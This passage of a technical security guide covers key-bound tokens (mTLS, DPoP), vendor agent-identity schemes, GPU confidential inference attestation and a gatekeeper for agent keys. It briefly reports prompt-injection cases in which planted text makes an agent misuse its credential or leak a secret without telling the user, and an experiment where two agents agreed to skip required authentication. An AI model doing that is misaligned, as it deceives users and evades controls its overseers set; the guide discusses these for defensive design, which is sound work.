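2. When the token arrives, B checks the issuer's signature and confirms that the key that made it may sign this type of token.
3. B checks the receiver's name, the expiry time and the permissions.
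4. B looks for the `cnf` field. If its policy requires binding for this caller, it refuses a token without one.
5. B gets the client certificate from its TLS software, and refuses the call if there isn't one. It hashes the certificate and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it returns HTTP status 401 with the error code `invalid_token`.

B has to ask for the certificate in step 1, before it has seen the token, so it cannot use the token to decide whether to ask. Campbell and colleagues expect many receivers to require mTLS for everything, or to serve mTLS callers at a separate address.

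B does not need to check who signed machine A's certificate, because the token identifies the caller and the certificate only proves possession of the key. The agent service could even sign the certificate itself. B therefore cannot verify where the key is stored. To restrict tokens to hardware-bound keys, the issuer must accept only certificates that it signed at enrolment after checking the TPM's attestation of the key.

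Step 5 is easy to get wrong. Microsoft's *Configure token binding with mTLS Proof-of-Possession (mTLS PoP)* includes sample receiver code that skips the hash comparison and accepts the token if the caller presents no certificate, so a thief can use a stolen token by leaving out the certificate. The sample also reads the token without validating the issuer's signature. A team that starts from this code should fix both problems. Duende Software, which makes a product for issuing tokens, recommends comparing the hashes early, ideally right after the standard token checks.

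The issuer can also omit the binding without returning an error. If a client registered for certificate-bound tokens connects without mTLS, *RFC 8705* lets the issuer either refuse the request or issue an unbound token. An issuer for hardware-bound services should refuse, but step 4 protects B if it doesn't.

Certificate renewal causes a more ordinary failure. The hash covers the whole certificate, so renewing it invalidates existing tokens even if the key stays the same. Suppose the agent service keeps 20 connections open to machine B and has replaced half of them since its certificate changed. A token bound to the new certificate works on the ten new connections and fails on the ten old ones, so the failures look random. The service should store each token with the certificate it is bound to, and get a new token whenever it gets a new certificate.

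### DPoP

With Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), the caller signs each request separately and the connection needs no client certificate. Fett, Campbell and colleagues specify it in *RFC 9449*, mainly for programs that cannot easily use mTLS, such as browser applications.

The agent service sends the issuer a small signed document, called a proof, with its request for a token. The issuer puts a hash of the proof's public key in the token, again under `cnf` but with the label `jkt`. For every call to machine B, the agent service signs a new proof and sends it in a header along with the token.

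| Field in the proof | Content | Misuse it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| `jwk` | The caller's public key | Signing with a key other than the one in the token |
| `htm` and `htu` | The request's method and address | Sending the proof to a different address |
| `iat` | The time of signing | Using an old proof |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Using the same proof twice |
| `ath` | A hash of the token | Using the proof with a different token |
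| `nonce` | A recent value from the receiver, if it requires one | Signing proofs long in advance |

Fett and colleagues list twelve checks for the receiver and allow them in any order. For machine B, a sensible order is:

1. Check that the request contains exactly one proof, that the proof has all the required fields, and that its `typ` label marks it as a DPoP proof. The label stops an attacker from passing off a document that the same key signed for another purpose.
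2. Check that the proof uses an approved public-key signature algorithm and contains no private key, then verify the signature with the key in `jwk`.
3. Compare the method and address with those of the actual request, ignoring any query in the address.
4. Check that the proof is recent. If B has given the caller a nonce, check that too. Refuse a `jti` that B has already seen.
5. Make the usual checks on the token. Then confirm that `ath` matches the token's hash and that the hash of the key in `jwk` matches `jkt`.

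The last comparison is essential because anyone can create a key pair and sign a valid proof with it. A receiver that only verifies the proof will accept a thief's own key.

At 1,000 calls a second and a 60-second limit on the age of proofs, machine B has to keep about 60,000 `jti` values in memory. If several servers share B's address, they need a shared record of these values, or a thief could send the same proof once to each server. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that a shared record isn't always practical. Without one, a captured proof keeps working at the same address until it passes the age limit.

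A proof also doesn't cover the request body, which for a model server contains the prompt. Someone who captures a token and a fresh proof can therefore send them with a different prompt. *RFC 9449* requires an encrypted connection, which normally prevents such a capture.

A DPoP token also loses its protection if a receiver accepts it as a bearer token. The caller labels the token as `DPoP` in the request, and a receiver that supports both types must refuse a bound token labeled `Bearer`. An older receiver that doesn't support DPoP will probably ignore the `cnf` field and accept the token. This lets an owner upgrade receivers one at a time, but a stolen token still works at every receiver not yet upgraded. The client should also check the token type in the issuer's reply. If the type is `Bearer`, the token isn't bound to a key, and a client that needs that protection should discard it.

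With DPoP the caller picks the key. Malware that can request tokens as the agent service could therefore generate its own key pair, send a proof made with it, and get a token bound to a key that the malware's operator holds. Machine B would then accept the operator's proofs from anywhere. To prevent this, the issuer should issue a token only if the key in the proof matches the service key it recorded at enrolment.

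### Choosing a binding

| | Certificate-bound token | DPoP token |
|---|---|---|
| Hash in the token covers | The whole client certificate | The public key only |
| After certificate renewal | The client needs a new token | The token still works if the key is the same |
| Signatures | One per connection | One per request |
| TPM time for 3.6 million calls in an hour | About 7 seconds, with 20 connections | About 341 hours |
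| What the signature protects | Everything sent over the connection | The method, the address and the token |
| If a proxy ends the TLS connection | The proxy has to compare the hashes or pass on the certificate | The proof passes through in a header |

The TPM times assume 341 milliseconds per signature, as in Sambrook and Sovio's tests. The delay would hardly matter for a service that makes a few calls a minute, but a busy agent service could not use DPoP with a TPM key. It could instead use a faster key, such as one in KeyGuard, or certificate-bound tokens.

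DPoP is easier to use behind a proxy than certificate-bound tokens are. Many services sit behind a load balancer, a proxy that spreads requests over several servers. If the load balancer ends the TLS connection, it receives machine A's certificate but the model server doesn't. The load balancer can compare the hashes itself or copy the certificate into a header for the model server to check. Campbell and colleagues leave the details of this handover to whoever runs the system.

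A certificate is public, so if the load balancer passes on whatever headers it receives, a thief can send the stolen token with a header containing a copy of A's certificate. The load balancer should therefore delete any such header from incoming requests before adding its own. The model server should accept connections only from the load balancer, or the thief can connect to it directly.

With DPoP, the model server can check the proof itself, however many proxies the request passes through. The main complication is that machine A signs the address it called, but a proxy may rewrite that address before forwarding the request, so the model server has to compare the proof with the original address. A dishonest proxy could also reuse a token and proof that pass through it, but only at the same address and only while the model server still accepts the proof.

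Certificate-bound tokens are usually the better choice for calls between A and B inside one company, because both machines already use mTLS and one signature per connection suits a TPM. DPoP makes more sense for calls that cross proxies the company doesn't control.

Some systems use both mTLS and DPoP. Google Cloud describes agents that use mTLS to reach a gateway, which enforces policy on their calls, and DPoP for their interactions beyond the gateway.

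### Google's Agent Identity

Google's Agent Identity binds tokens to keys by default. It gives each agent a name in SPIFFE format and a 24-hour certificate that Google renews automatically. It works on Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in containers; on Agent Runtime, Google's managed hosting for agents; and in Gemini Enterprise.

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* explains how an owner turns it on. After that, an agent's call to a Google service, such as cloud storage, goes like this:

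1. The owner deploys the agent with its identity type set to agent identity. Google creates the name and the certificate.
2. The agent's client library asks for an access token, and Google issues one bound to the certificate.
3. The library connects to the storage service over mTLS with the certificate and sends the token.
4. A policy that Google manages, called Context-Aware Access, requires the certificate and the token to match.

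If somebody copies the token and tries to use it outside the agent's environment, the service returns a 401 error with the message "Context-Aware Access requirements are not met". This message in the logs means that either someone has stolen a token or a program is misconfigured.

The owner can opt out by setting the variable `GOOGLE_API_PREVENT_AGENT_TOKEN_SHARING_FOR_GCP_SERVICES` to `False` when creating the agent. Google offers this for unusual cases, such as agents that need to share tokens, but strongly discourages it because it leaves the agent open to credential theft. A security team can search the configuration of every deployment for this setting.

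According to Google Cloud's *Authenticate your AI agents*, calls between agents on Cloud Run use an identity token that names the receiving service and is unbound by default. The same applies to calls from an agent to an MCP server on Cloud Run. Anyone who copies an unbound token can use it, but only at the named service.

To get a bound token, the calling agent reads its certificate from a file and sends it to Google's metadata server, a local service that supplies credentials to the program. It then calls the receiver at a separate mTLS address. Google's Python libraries request bound tokens automatically when they find the certificate, but code that fetches a token the ordinary way gets an unbound one, so two agents in the same project can have different protection depending on how their developers wrote the call.

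On Cloud Run, the private key is stored in a file, `private_key.pem`, in the same folder as the certificate. The token is bound to a key that is not itself bound to hardware. Code that can read the folder can copy the certificate and the key, fetch a bound token, and use all three on another machine until the token expires. Google's default policy, which it describes as making stolen credentials impossible to replay, prevents replay of a token stolen alone but not of one stolen together with the key file.

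The next table shows whether each attacker can make the agent service's calls from another machine:

| Attacker | Bearer token | Key-bound token, key in a file | Key-bound token, key in a TPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a copy of the token from a log or a dishonest receiver | Yes | No | No |
| Steers the agent | Yes, if the agent reveals the token | Only if the agent also reveals the key file | No |
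| Runs code under the agent service's account | Yes | Yes | Only with fresh signatures from machine A |
| Administers machine A | Yes | Yes | Only with fresh signatures from machine A |
| Has physical access | Yes, if they can read the memory or disk | Yes, if they can read the memory or disk | Only with a successful attack on the TPM or signatures from machine A |

A caller has to send its token to every service it calls. Fett and colleagues describe a compromised service that tries the tokens it receives at other services. An agent that calls dozens of MCP servers from different developers is especially exposed to this attack. Binding the token to a key protects the agent, even when the key is in a file, because the receiver sees the token and the certificate but never the private key. Tokens that each name a single receiver also prevent the attack, but Fett and colleagues consider them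 too cumbersome for many systems.

None of the three columns covers an attacker who gets the agent itself to make a harmful call from machine A.

### Microsoft's managed identities

Microsoft has built a flow that also protects the key. A managed identity is an identity that Azure attaches to a virtual machine, so that programs there can get tokens without storing a secret. In the version with key-bound tokens, Microsoft's login library does the following on machine A:

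1. It creates a private key in KeyGuard, the hypervisor-protected storage on Windows.
2. It sends evidence about the key to Azure's attestation service, which confirms that KeyGuard holds it.
3. It requests a certificate for the key from Azure's credential service for virtual machines.
4. It connects to Entra ID with the certificate and gets a token that contains the certificate's hash, in the same `cnf` field that *RFC 8705* defines.
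5. The program calls the receiver over mTLS with that certificate and labels the token `MTLS_POP` instead of `Bearer`.

If an administrator of machine A copies the token and the certificate, neither works elsewhere, because the key stays in KeyGuard. This setup differs from Google's file because of the attestation in step 2. Without attestation, the library could bind a token to a key in ordinary memory, and the token would look the same to the receiver. Attestation is optional and comes in a separate package (NuGet, *Microsoft.Identity.Client.KeyAttestation 4.88.0*), so an owner has to make sure that programs use it.

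Far fewer customers can use Microsoft's token binding than Google's version. Microsoft calls it a private preview that is not open to every client. It supports only tokens for programs acting on their own behalf, not on behalf of a user. The managed-identity flow also requires Windows, whose TLS component can sign with a key that programs cannot export, so an agent service on Linux needs another solution.

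The receiver may also need custom code. Microsoft lists token binding as an option for calls to customers' own services, but its *Proof-of-Possession (PoP) tokens* says it has a validator for its own services and no ready-made one for customers. Customers' developers therefore have to write the comparison themselves, which makes the missing check in Microsoft's sample more serious.

A restart of machine A also breaks the binding, because the certificate outlives its KeyGuard key. In *Detect dead KeyGuard keys and purge orphan IMDSv2 mTLS certs on reboot*, gladjohn describes variants of this fault. In one, the next call failed while opening the connection, and the library then recovered. In another, the library's error handling missed the problem. A program that stores its tokens on disk should discard them after a restart, because the library will get a new certificate with a different hash.

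### Anthropic's short-lived bearer tokens

Anthropic's workload identity federation (WIF) relies on token expiry instead of binding access tokens to a key. Anthropic's *WIF reference* gives the access token's type as "Always `Bearer`", so machine A's TPM cannot protect the token, even if the TPM helped obtain the identity token exchanged for it. Each access token authorizes requests as one service account, and Anthropic records each exchange and request against that account in the customer's audit logs.

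The access token's lifetime depends on two numbers. The customer's rule sets a lifetime *L*, which can be anything from 60 to 86,400 seconds and is 3,600 by default. The identity token that the program presents has *r* seconds left. According to Anthropic, the access token then lasts for

lifetime = max(60, min(*L*, 2*r*)) seconds.

| Time left on the identity token | Rule's setting | Access token lasts |
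|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 10 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 1 hour | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| 20 seconds | 1 hour | 60 seconds |

The rule also limits a thief who copies an identity token with five minutes left to at most ten minutes of access. If the thief exchanges it at once, the access token expires ten minutes after the theft. If the thief waits two minutes, the identity token has three minutes left, so the access token lasts six minutes and expires eight minutes after the theft. The longer the thief waits, the sooner the access token expires, until the last 30 seconds, when the 60-second minimum applies. Even then, the access token expires within six minutes of the theft.

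Even with the 24-hour setting, the access token can last at most two hours unless the customer raises Anthropic's default one-hour limit on the total lifetime of identity tokens. Anthropic refuses identity tokens that exceed this limit.

A token that lasts two minutes or less is due for replacement as soon as it arrives, because the client library tries to renew tokens two minutes before they expire. If renewal fails, the library keeps using the old token, but from 30 seconds before expiry a failed exchange causes an error. With a ten-minute token, the library therefore has a minute and a half to recover from a fault.

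When the library uses a configuration profile, it also saves the access token in a file that only the program's account can read. Other users on machine A can't read the token, but a malicious package running under the agent service's account can.

### Expiry or binding

Short lifetimes are the easier improvement. They work with every receiver, programming language and proxy, and they keep working when a certificate is replaced. They also make up for the difficulty of revoking tokens. For example, the tokens that Claude presents to customers' own systems can't be revoked early, according to Anthropic's *token reference*. If a customer removes a gateway that Claude uses, any token already issued for it expires within ten minutes, so the customer can just wait.

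But somebody who copies a token at a random moment has, on average, 30 minutes left to use it if it lasts an hour, and five if it lasts ten minutes. Five minutes is enough for an automated attack to read a database or send thousands of prompts. Even a one-minute lifetime doesn't stop malware that stays on machine A and keeps stealing new tokens.

Shortening lifetimes further soon strains the issuer. If 200 services each use one-hour tokens, the issuer signs about 200 tokens an hour. With one-minute tokens, it signs at least 12,000, more than the roughly 10,500 an hour that a single TPM could sign. If the issuer failed, every service would also stop within about a minute.

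Binding a token to a key prevents a thief who has only the token from using it, but it requires renewing certificates, checking the binding correctly at every receiver, and taking special care with proxies. An owner can give bound tokens longer lifetimes, so services need to request new ones from the issuer less often. The tokens should still expire, because a service can keep using its old token until then, even after the owner withdraws its permissions.

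In the running example, the owner should first replace static keys with tokens that last an hour or less, since this works everywhere and stops thieves who are too slow to use a token before it expires. The owner should then bind tokens to keys for calls between A and B, because the same company controls both ends. For outside model providers that accept only bearer tokens, the owner can set lifetimes of five to ten minutes and give each agent its own service account with few permissions.

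### Testing the binding

The test is to replay a captured token from another machine. The engineer captures a token on machine A, confirms that A can call machine B with it, and copies it to machine C, which can also reach B. C has its own valid certificate from the same issuer. The engineer then makes four attempts from C:

| What C presents with A's token | Expected result | What it means if the call succeeds |
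|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 401 error, or no connection | B accepts the bound token as a bearer token |
| C's own certificate and key | 401 error | B checks the certificate and the token separately |
| A's certificate with C's key | The connection fails | B does not check possession of the private key |
| A's certificate and a copy of A's key file | C cannot load the key | The token is key-bound, but A's key is not hardware-bound |

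After the last attempt, the engineer calls B from machine A again with the same token. This call should succeed. If it fails, the token may have expired, so the earlier refusals don't show that B checks the token's binding to the key.

On Cloud Run, with a bound token and the documented key file, the first three attempts should fail and the fourth should succeed. With an access token from Anthropic, even the first attempt should succeed from any network the account allows. The engineer should therefore repeat that attempt after the token expires and confirm that it fails.

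For DPoP, the engineer sends the token from C without a proof and with the label `Bearer`, then with a proof signed by a new key, and finally with a proof that machine A has already used. B should refuse all three. If a proxy terminates TLS, the engineer also sends a request with A's certificate in a header, first through the proxy and then directly to the model server.

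## Attesting inference servers that use GPUs

A key-bound token lets machine B check which machine is calling, but it doesn't protect the agent service's prompt after B accepts the call. Anyone who controls B might then be able to read the prompt. The prompt and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training produced, both pass through B's main processor and at least one GPU, the accelerator that does most of the model's arithmetic. The model's owner may want to keep the weights secret.

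A confidential VM's attestation report covers only what the CPU protects. If a host administrator turns off the GPU's protection, the report can stay the same even though the host can read prompts and weights in GPU memory. The GPU therefore has to supply its own evidence.

### Evidence from the GPU

The processor and GPU usually come from different makers. On a server with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, a common GPU for AI, a verifier uses Intel's certificates to check the confidential VM's attestation and NVIDIA's to check the GPU's. Each device also has its own firmware, with its own flaws and updates.

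Much of NVIDIA's system is closed. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, pieced together how the H100 works from patents, talks and experiments with its open-source driver. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key, and the identity key signs a certificate for it. A verifier inside the confidential VM then does the following:

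1. It collects a chain of five certificates that ends at NVIDIA's root. Three of them come from the driver, so the verifier replaces the root with its own copy in case somebody has tampered with the driver. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.
2. It requests a signed report with 64 records, which contain hashes of the GPU's firmware and settings, and checks the signature.
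3. It downloads NVIDIA's signed reference values for the driver and firmware versions named in the report, and compares them with the records.
4. If everything matches, the VM's owner can switch the GPU to a state called READY.

The last step is a choice made by software in the VM, so the VM's measured startup code has to enforce it.

### The link between processor and GPU

The H100 cannot read the confidential VM's encrypted memory directly, and the host can observe traffic between them. The driver and the GPU therefore agree on a shared secret through SPDM, a standard protocol for secure sessions between devices, and derive separate keys for each direction and purpose. To send a prompt, the VM encrypts it and puts the ciphertext in a buffer that both can access. The GPU decrypts it into a protected region of its memory.

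The host can copy that buffer but gets only ciphertext. It can still learn a little. Gu, Stephen and colleagues found that some command headers were readable and that large transfers took noticeably longer than small ones.

In the running example, machine B would start like this:

1. The processor measures and starts the confidential VM. Its image contains the GPU driver, the GPU verifier and the startup code.
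2. The driver sets up the encrypted session with the GPU.
3. The verifier checks the GPU's evidence and confirms that confidential mode is on.
4. The startup code switches the GPU to READY and requests the key for the weights.
5. The startup code decrypts the weights, checks their hash and loads them into the GPU.
6. The inference software starts and accepts calls.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes steps 2 and 3 in the opposite order, where the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. Either order is safe if no prompts or model weights reach the GPU before the attestation check.

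An outside party that checks both devices may also receive valid evidence from a processor and a GPU in different machines, as with relayed evidence in general. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, a draft from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), proposes a single signed result for the processor, the VM and its GPUs. One field records whether the verifier could prove that all the parts belong together. The field is optional and can contain "unknown", so a key service should require the value "true". The draft also requires the host to block anyone from adding a GPU later, because the result describes the machine only at the moment of the check.

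The draft does not suit every model server because it assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data with each other. Large models often have to run across several GPUs that constantly exchange data. Newer hardware can protect that traffic. Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight NVIDIA B200s, the successor to the H100, with encrypted links between the GPUs. Intel (2026) offers a service that attests a confidential VM and its GPUs in one workflow, including on servers with several H100s or B200s.

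### Releasing keys to an attested server

The owner can store the weights encrypted and release their key only to a machine that passes attestation, as with an issuer's signing key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a key service can deliver the key through an untrusted host. Machine B's startup code creates a temporary key pair inside the confidential VM and includes the public key in its evidence. If the evidence matches the policy, the key service encrypts the weights key with that public key and sends the encrypted key back through the host's software, which cannot decrypt it.

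The same exchange can release a key for prompts or stored conversations. The model server's own private identity key is safer if it is never transferred. The VM can create the key itself, and the issuer can sign a certificate for it after checking the evidence, as at enrolment. Key release is useful when several servers have to share one identity key.

Trustee, an open-source key service, has one component that receives requests and releases secrets, another that verifies evidence, and a third that holds the reference values. By default, it refuses requests without valid evidence, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation*. Red Hat's version has separate policies for the processor check, the GPU check and the release decision, according to Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*. An owner can therefore write a strict processor policy and forget to make the release depend on the GPU. Red Hat's *Chapter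 1. Discover* says that this version also sends GPU evidence to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. An outage there could stop new model servers from starting.

Where the key service runs affects who can bypass the policy. A cloud provider's service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the owner's cloud administrator account can edit the policy and decrypt the weights without any attested server. Running the service on the owner's machine avoids relying on the cloud account, but the owner's administrators can still change the policy, and the owner has to build the evidence checks correctly. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe running the key service inside the confidential environment, so that the key never leaves it. This is the hardest option to build, since the key may exist only in memory that a restart erases. For rarely loaded models, the owner can keep the key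 service offline until a server needs it.

### Where a prompt is readable

When the agent service sends a prompt to machine B, the prompt alternates between plaintext and ciphertext:

| Place | Form | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent service on machine A | Plaintext | Software under the same account, A's administrators |
| Network between A and B | Ciphertext | Nobody without the connection's keys |
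| Host software on B | Ciphertext | Nobody without the connection's keys |
| Inference software in B's confidential VM | Plaintext | Code inside the VM |
| Buffer between the VM and the GPU | Ciphertext | Nobody without the session's keys |
| Protected GPU memory | Plaintext on an H100 | The model's code, or someone who opens the GPU package |

The answer takes the same route back. The weights are ciphertext in storage and plaintext in the VM and the GPU.

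Sources disagree about the last row, on whether GPU memory is encrypted. *C8s* (2026), a design for clusters of confidential servers, describes it as encrypted. Gu, Stephen and colleagues found that the H100 relies on access controls instead, because NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the package and probe the memory. Their account is more detailed and specific to this GPU, so an owner should assume that data in H100 memory is unencrypted.

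The table also assumes that the encrypted connection from A ends inside the confidential VM. If a load balancer outside the VM decrypts the traffic, the prompt is readable there, however well B protects its GPU. Logs and temporary files can also expose the prompt, because anything the inference software writes to an ordinary disk leaves the protected memory.

### Anthropic's design

In June 2025, Anthropic published a design for its own models in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*. In this design, two servers need to handle readable prompts. The API server receives the request and turns the text into tokens, the small units of text a model processes. The inference server runs the model.

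Anthropic wants to keep most of the inference server away from plaintext, including the parts that its engineers change often. A small program called the loader runs in a separate virtual machine and handles the sensitive data. A request would travel like this:

1. The prompt arrives encrypted at the API server, which decrypts it, processes it and encrypts it again.
2. The inference server receives the ciphertext and passes it to the loader.
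3. The loader decrypts the prompt and sends it to the accelerator.
4. The loader encrypts the answer before returning it through the inference server and the API server.

A key server releases the keys only to a loader that proves, with measurements from a TPM, that it is running approved code with debugging disabled. The loader runs only accelerator programs that Anthropic's build system has signed, and the build system signs a program after several engineers have reviewed its code. An intruder who controls the rest of the inference server can send requests to the loader but cannot make it run a new program that copies out the weights.

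A signature does not show that a program is still safe, so the loader would also need a way to refuse old signed programs with known flaws. Anthropic considers the security of the API server equally important but does not describe how to achieve it.

The largest gap is between the loader and the accelerator. Not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, and Anthropic says the features for sharing encrypted memory with them are not well established. Until those features mature, Anthropic relies on its cloud providers to secure the hypervisor and the data center. The design would therefore protect prompts and weights from an intruder in Anthropic's own software before it could protect them from a malicious cloud provider.

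All of this is a proposal. Anthropic said it was building a system along these lines, but called the work early research and said it was too soon to predict what the system would offer. The company was only exploring letting outside parties check the code and run their own key servers, which would let customers rely less on Anthropic's word. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents a rival open design, notes that Anthropic's paper did not include an implementation others could deploy. In November 2026, researchers still described Anthropic's work as in progress.

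### A working implementation

*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) presents CORDE, a confidential system for agents. Even with confidential inference, an agent may have to send private data to a search engine or another outside service, and CORDE addresses this weakness. It keeps user data inside the confidential VM by default. Before any data leaves, CORDE records the exact contents, the recipient and the reason in a log that the user can read.

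In one demonstration, a web page tricked the agent into sending a user's secret to an outside address, and the agent's answer did not mention it. CORDE does not prevent such leaks, but the log contained the full request, so the user could discover this one.

CORDE runs an inference service and a log service in separate confidential VMs. Attestation covers different things in each:

| Service | What attestation covers |
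|---|---|
| Inference | The VM image, the containers' hashes, startup commands and attached storage, the GPU verifier, and the expected hashes of the model's files |
| Log | The containers' hashes and startup settings, and a rule that writable storage must be encrypted |

The weights are too large to include in the image, so the service downloads them separately. Its startup code checks them against the hashes in the image before vLLM, the inference software, can load them.

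Users of CORDE check only the VM's evidence, not the GPU's. The VM's evidence covers a GPU verifier and a rule that vLLM starts only if the GPU passes and is in full confidential mode. If the measurements are right and vLLM answers, the GPU must have passed, so the user's software needs to handle only one kind of evidence. But every user depends on the same GPU verifier being correct, and on nobody changing the GPU after the check. An attacker who could forge the processor's evidence could also pass off an unprotected GPU as protected.

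Measurements alone are not enough to identify the log service. The provider could run two copies of the approved log software, record a disclosure in one and show the user the other. Both copies would pass attestation. CORDE therefore gives each log its own key pair and ties connections to that key through proxies, small programs that handle attestation and encryption for each service:

1. Each proxy starts with a fixed configuration that contains the other service's expected measurements and the log's public key.
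2. The proxies attest to each other over an encrypted connection and compare hashes of their configurations.
3. The log's proxy checks that the log software beside it holds the expected key.
4. Only then do the proxies let application traffic through.

Under the same rule, the log service releases the key for stored conversations only to an inference service that has the approved measurements and is tied to the same log. An owner with several identical model servers needs a similar check if only some of them may serve a particular customer.

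Shiina and colleagues ran CORDE on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with an H100 and the open model Qwen3-32B. Over 723 agent tasks, recording the disclosures added 0.44% to the average task time. This figure excludes the overhead of confidential computing, because the baseline system also used it. All 13,402 tool requests observed from outside matched a record in the log. In fault tests, the proxies blocked traffic when the log's identity or the configuration was wrong. The tests support the design but don't prove it secure, and the design still depends on vLLM to keep users' data separate.

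### Google's Confidential Space

Google offers GPU attestation to customers in Confidential Space, a service that runs a customer's container in a confidential VM. Google's attestation service checks the VM and signs a token describing it. The VM can then present the token to a key service. Google Cloud's *Attestation token claims* lists the token's contents, and four fields matter most for a model server:

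| Field | Value to require | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| `swname` | `CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE` | Other operating system images |
| `dbgstat` | `disabled-since-boot` | Debugging images, which can have the same `swname` |
| `image_digest` | The hash of the approved container | A changed container |
| `cc_mode` | `ON` | A GPU with its protection off or only partly on |

The last field can also be `DEVTOOLS`, a mode in which the GPU follows the same steps as in `ON` but without the security protections. The model server would still run normally, so normal operation is not evidence of protection. The token also lists the container's startup arguments and environment variables, which a policy should restrict too if they can change where the server sends data or which model it loads.

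According to the documentation, `cc_mode` attests only to the GPU's driver, not to the whole device. The token also includes the GPU's firmware version and a unique identifier, which a policy can check against a list. Confidential Space supports one H100 per VM, so a model too large for a single GPU needs another platform.

### What the protection costs

Recent measurements range from almost nothing to more than a third of a server's output. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a rented Google Cloud server with confidential mode on and off. Asad and Grunseid did the same on their own server with B200s. The table shows how many fewer tokens per second each setup produced in confidential mode:

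| Hardware | Model | Workload | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 H100 | Mistral-7B | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| 1 H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen3-8B | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 34–39% |
| 1 B200 | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 to 32 requests at once, patched software | Under 1% |
| 4 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, long answers | 1.5% |
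| 8 B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | 32 requests at once, long answers | 3.6% |

Wang and colleagues divide the difference by the confidential server's output, so they report the first two losses as 17.7% and 21.1%. These percentages are the extra capacity an owner needs. Replacing 100 ordinary GPUs running Mistral-7B would take about 118 confidential ones. The wait for an answer to begin also grew by 21.8% with Mistral-7B and 27.8% with Qwen3-30B-A3B.

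Encrypting the data accounts for little of the loss on a single GPU. Asad and Grunseid traced much of it to the commands that the processor sends to the GPU, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. One test with vLLM needed about 185 commands for each step of text generation:

185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

The measured delay was 2.28 milliseconds, on a step that normally took 4.51 milliseconds. The remedy is to record a sequence of commands once and have the GPU replay it as a unit. The 34–39% loss occurred for a different reason, which was that confidential mode made the GPU wait while the processor copied out each new token. A software patch let the GPU's work and the copying overlap again.

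When a server uses several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds overhead that such patches cannot remove. The overhead is highest for short answers, and reached about 14% on eight B200s when answers were 256 tokens long.

The B200 study comes from two people at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low reported losses, but the study includes bad results as well as good ones. The H100 study did not trace the causes of its losses, so it is unclear whether the same patches would have helped. Its recommendation to reserve 15% to 25% more capacity is a reasonable start for a single H100, and the owner can reduce the reserve after testing the actual model. Neither study reports how much time attestation adds to server startup.

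### Testing key release

The engineer uses a test key with the same policy as the real one, as when testing the issuer. Each attempt below uses a newly started VM, because a VM from an earlier attempt might still hold the key in memory.

| Change to machine B | Expected result | What it means if the key service releases the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | Key released | The policy accepts the approved server |
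| GPU confidential mode off | Refused | The policy checks only the processor |
| GPU in `DEVTOOLS` mode | Refused | The policy checks for a GPU but not its mode |
| Container with one reworded log message | Refused | The policy does not check the container's hash |
| Debugging image | Refused | An administrator could read the key inside the VM |

In NVIDIA's tutorial for Trustee, a client without confidential hardware gets the message "Access denied by policy". A broken server could get the same message, so the engineer should look up the reason for each refusal in the verifier's log.

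When a system leaves the GPU check to the VM, as CORDE does, the startup code must run that check before it requests any key. Turning off the GPU's protection may not change the VM's measurements, so a key service that receives only those measurements would still approve the request. An engineer can test the startup code by turning off the GPU's protection and confirming that the key service's log shows no request.

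## Letting an AI agent use a key it cannot read

The checks so far let machine B confirm that a call comes from the agent service on machine A. They don't show who caused the agent service to make it.

While an ordinary program calls the services its developers chose, an agent's calls depend partly on the text it reads, so instructions planted in a bug report can make the agent service use its own credential to send an attacker's request. Agents also start other programs, as when a coding agent installs packages and runs tests. These usually run under the agent's own account, so a malicious package can reach the same files and TPM as the agent.

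A TPM stops the bug report and the package from copying the key, but both can still get signatures made with it. The owner therefore needs something between the agent and the key that decides which requests to sign. It has to run outside the agent, because text that misleads the model can also make it ignore its own rules. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites an experiment in which two agents were supposed to authenticate each other. In one run, they agreed to skip the check in one direction, against their stated policy.

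### The Agent Authenticator

In November 2026 Ganesan published a design for such a gatekeeper, the Agent Authenticator. It adapts passkeys, the login keys that phones and laptops often keep in secure hardware. Each passkey works for one website, and the browser identifies the site requesting a signature, so a fake login page cannot get a signature that the real site would accept. An agent cannot use a passkey by itself because every use requires a person's gesture, such as a touch.

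The design separates four roles:

- The agent is the model-driven process and every program it starts. Ganesan treats all of it as untrusted.
- The runtime launches the agent and owns its network connections.
- The authenticator is a separate process, outside the agent's account or sandbox. It holds the keys in secure hardware and decides whether to sign.
- The approver is a person with an ordinary passkey.

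The runtime, not the model, gives the authenticator the name of the service the agent is calling, which it takes from the live TLS connection. Suppose planted text leads the model to log in to an attacker's server that poses as the company's code host. If the model supplied the name, it might give the code host's name, and the attacker could forward the resulting signature to the real code host. The runtime instead supplies the name of the attacker's server, for which the authenticator has no key.

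Each agent has a separate key for each service, so three agents that each use four services need 12 keys. A signature for the code host is useless at the package registry, and the owner can revoke one agent's access to one service without affecting anything else.

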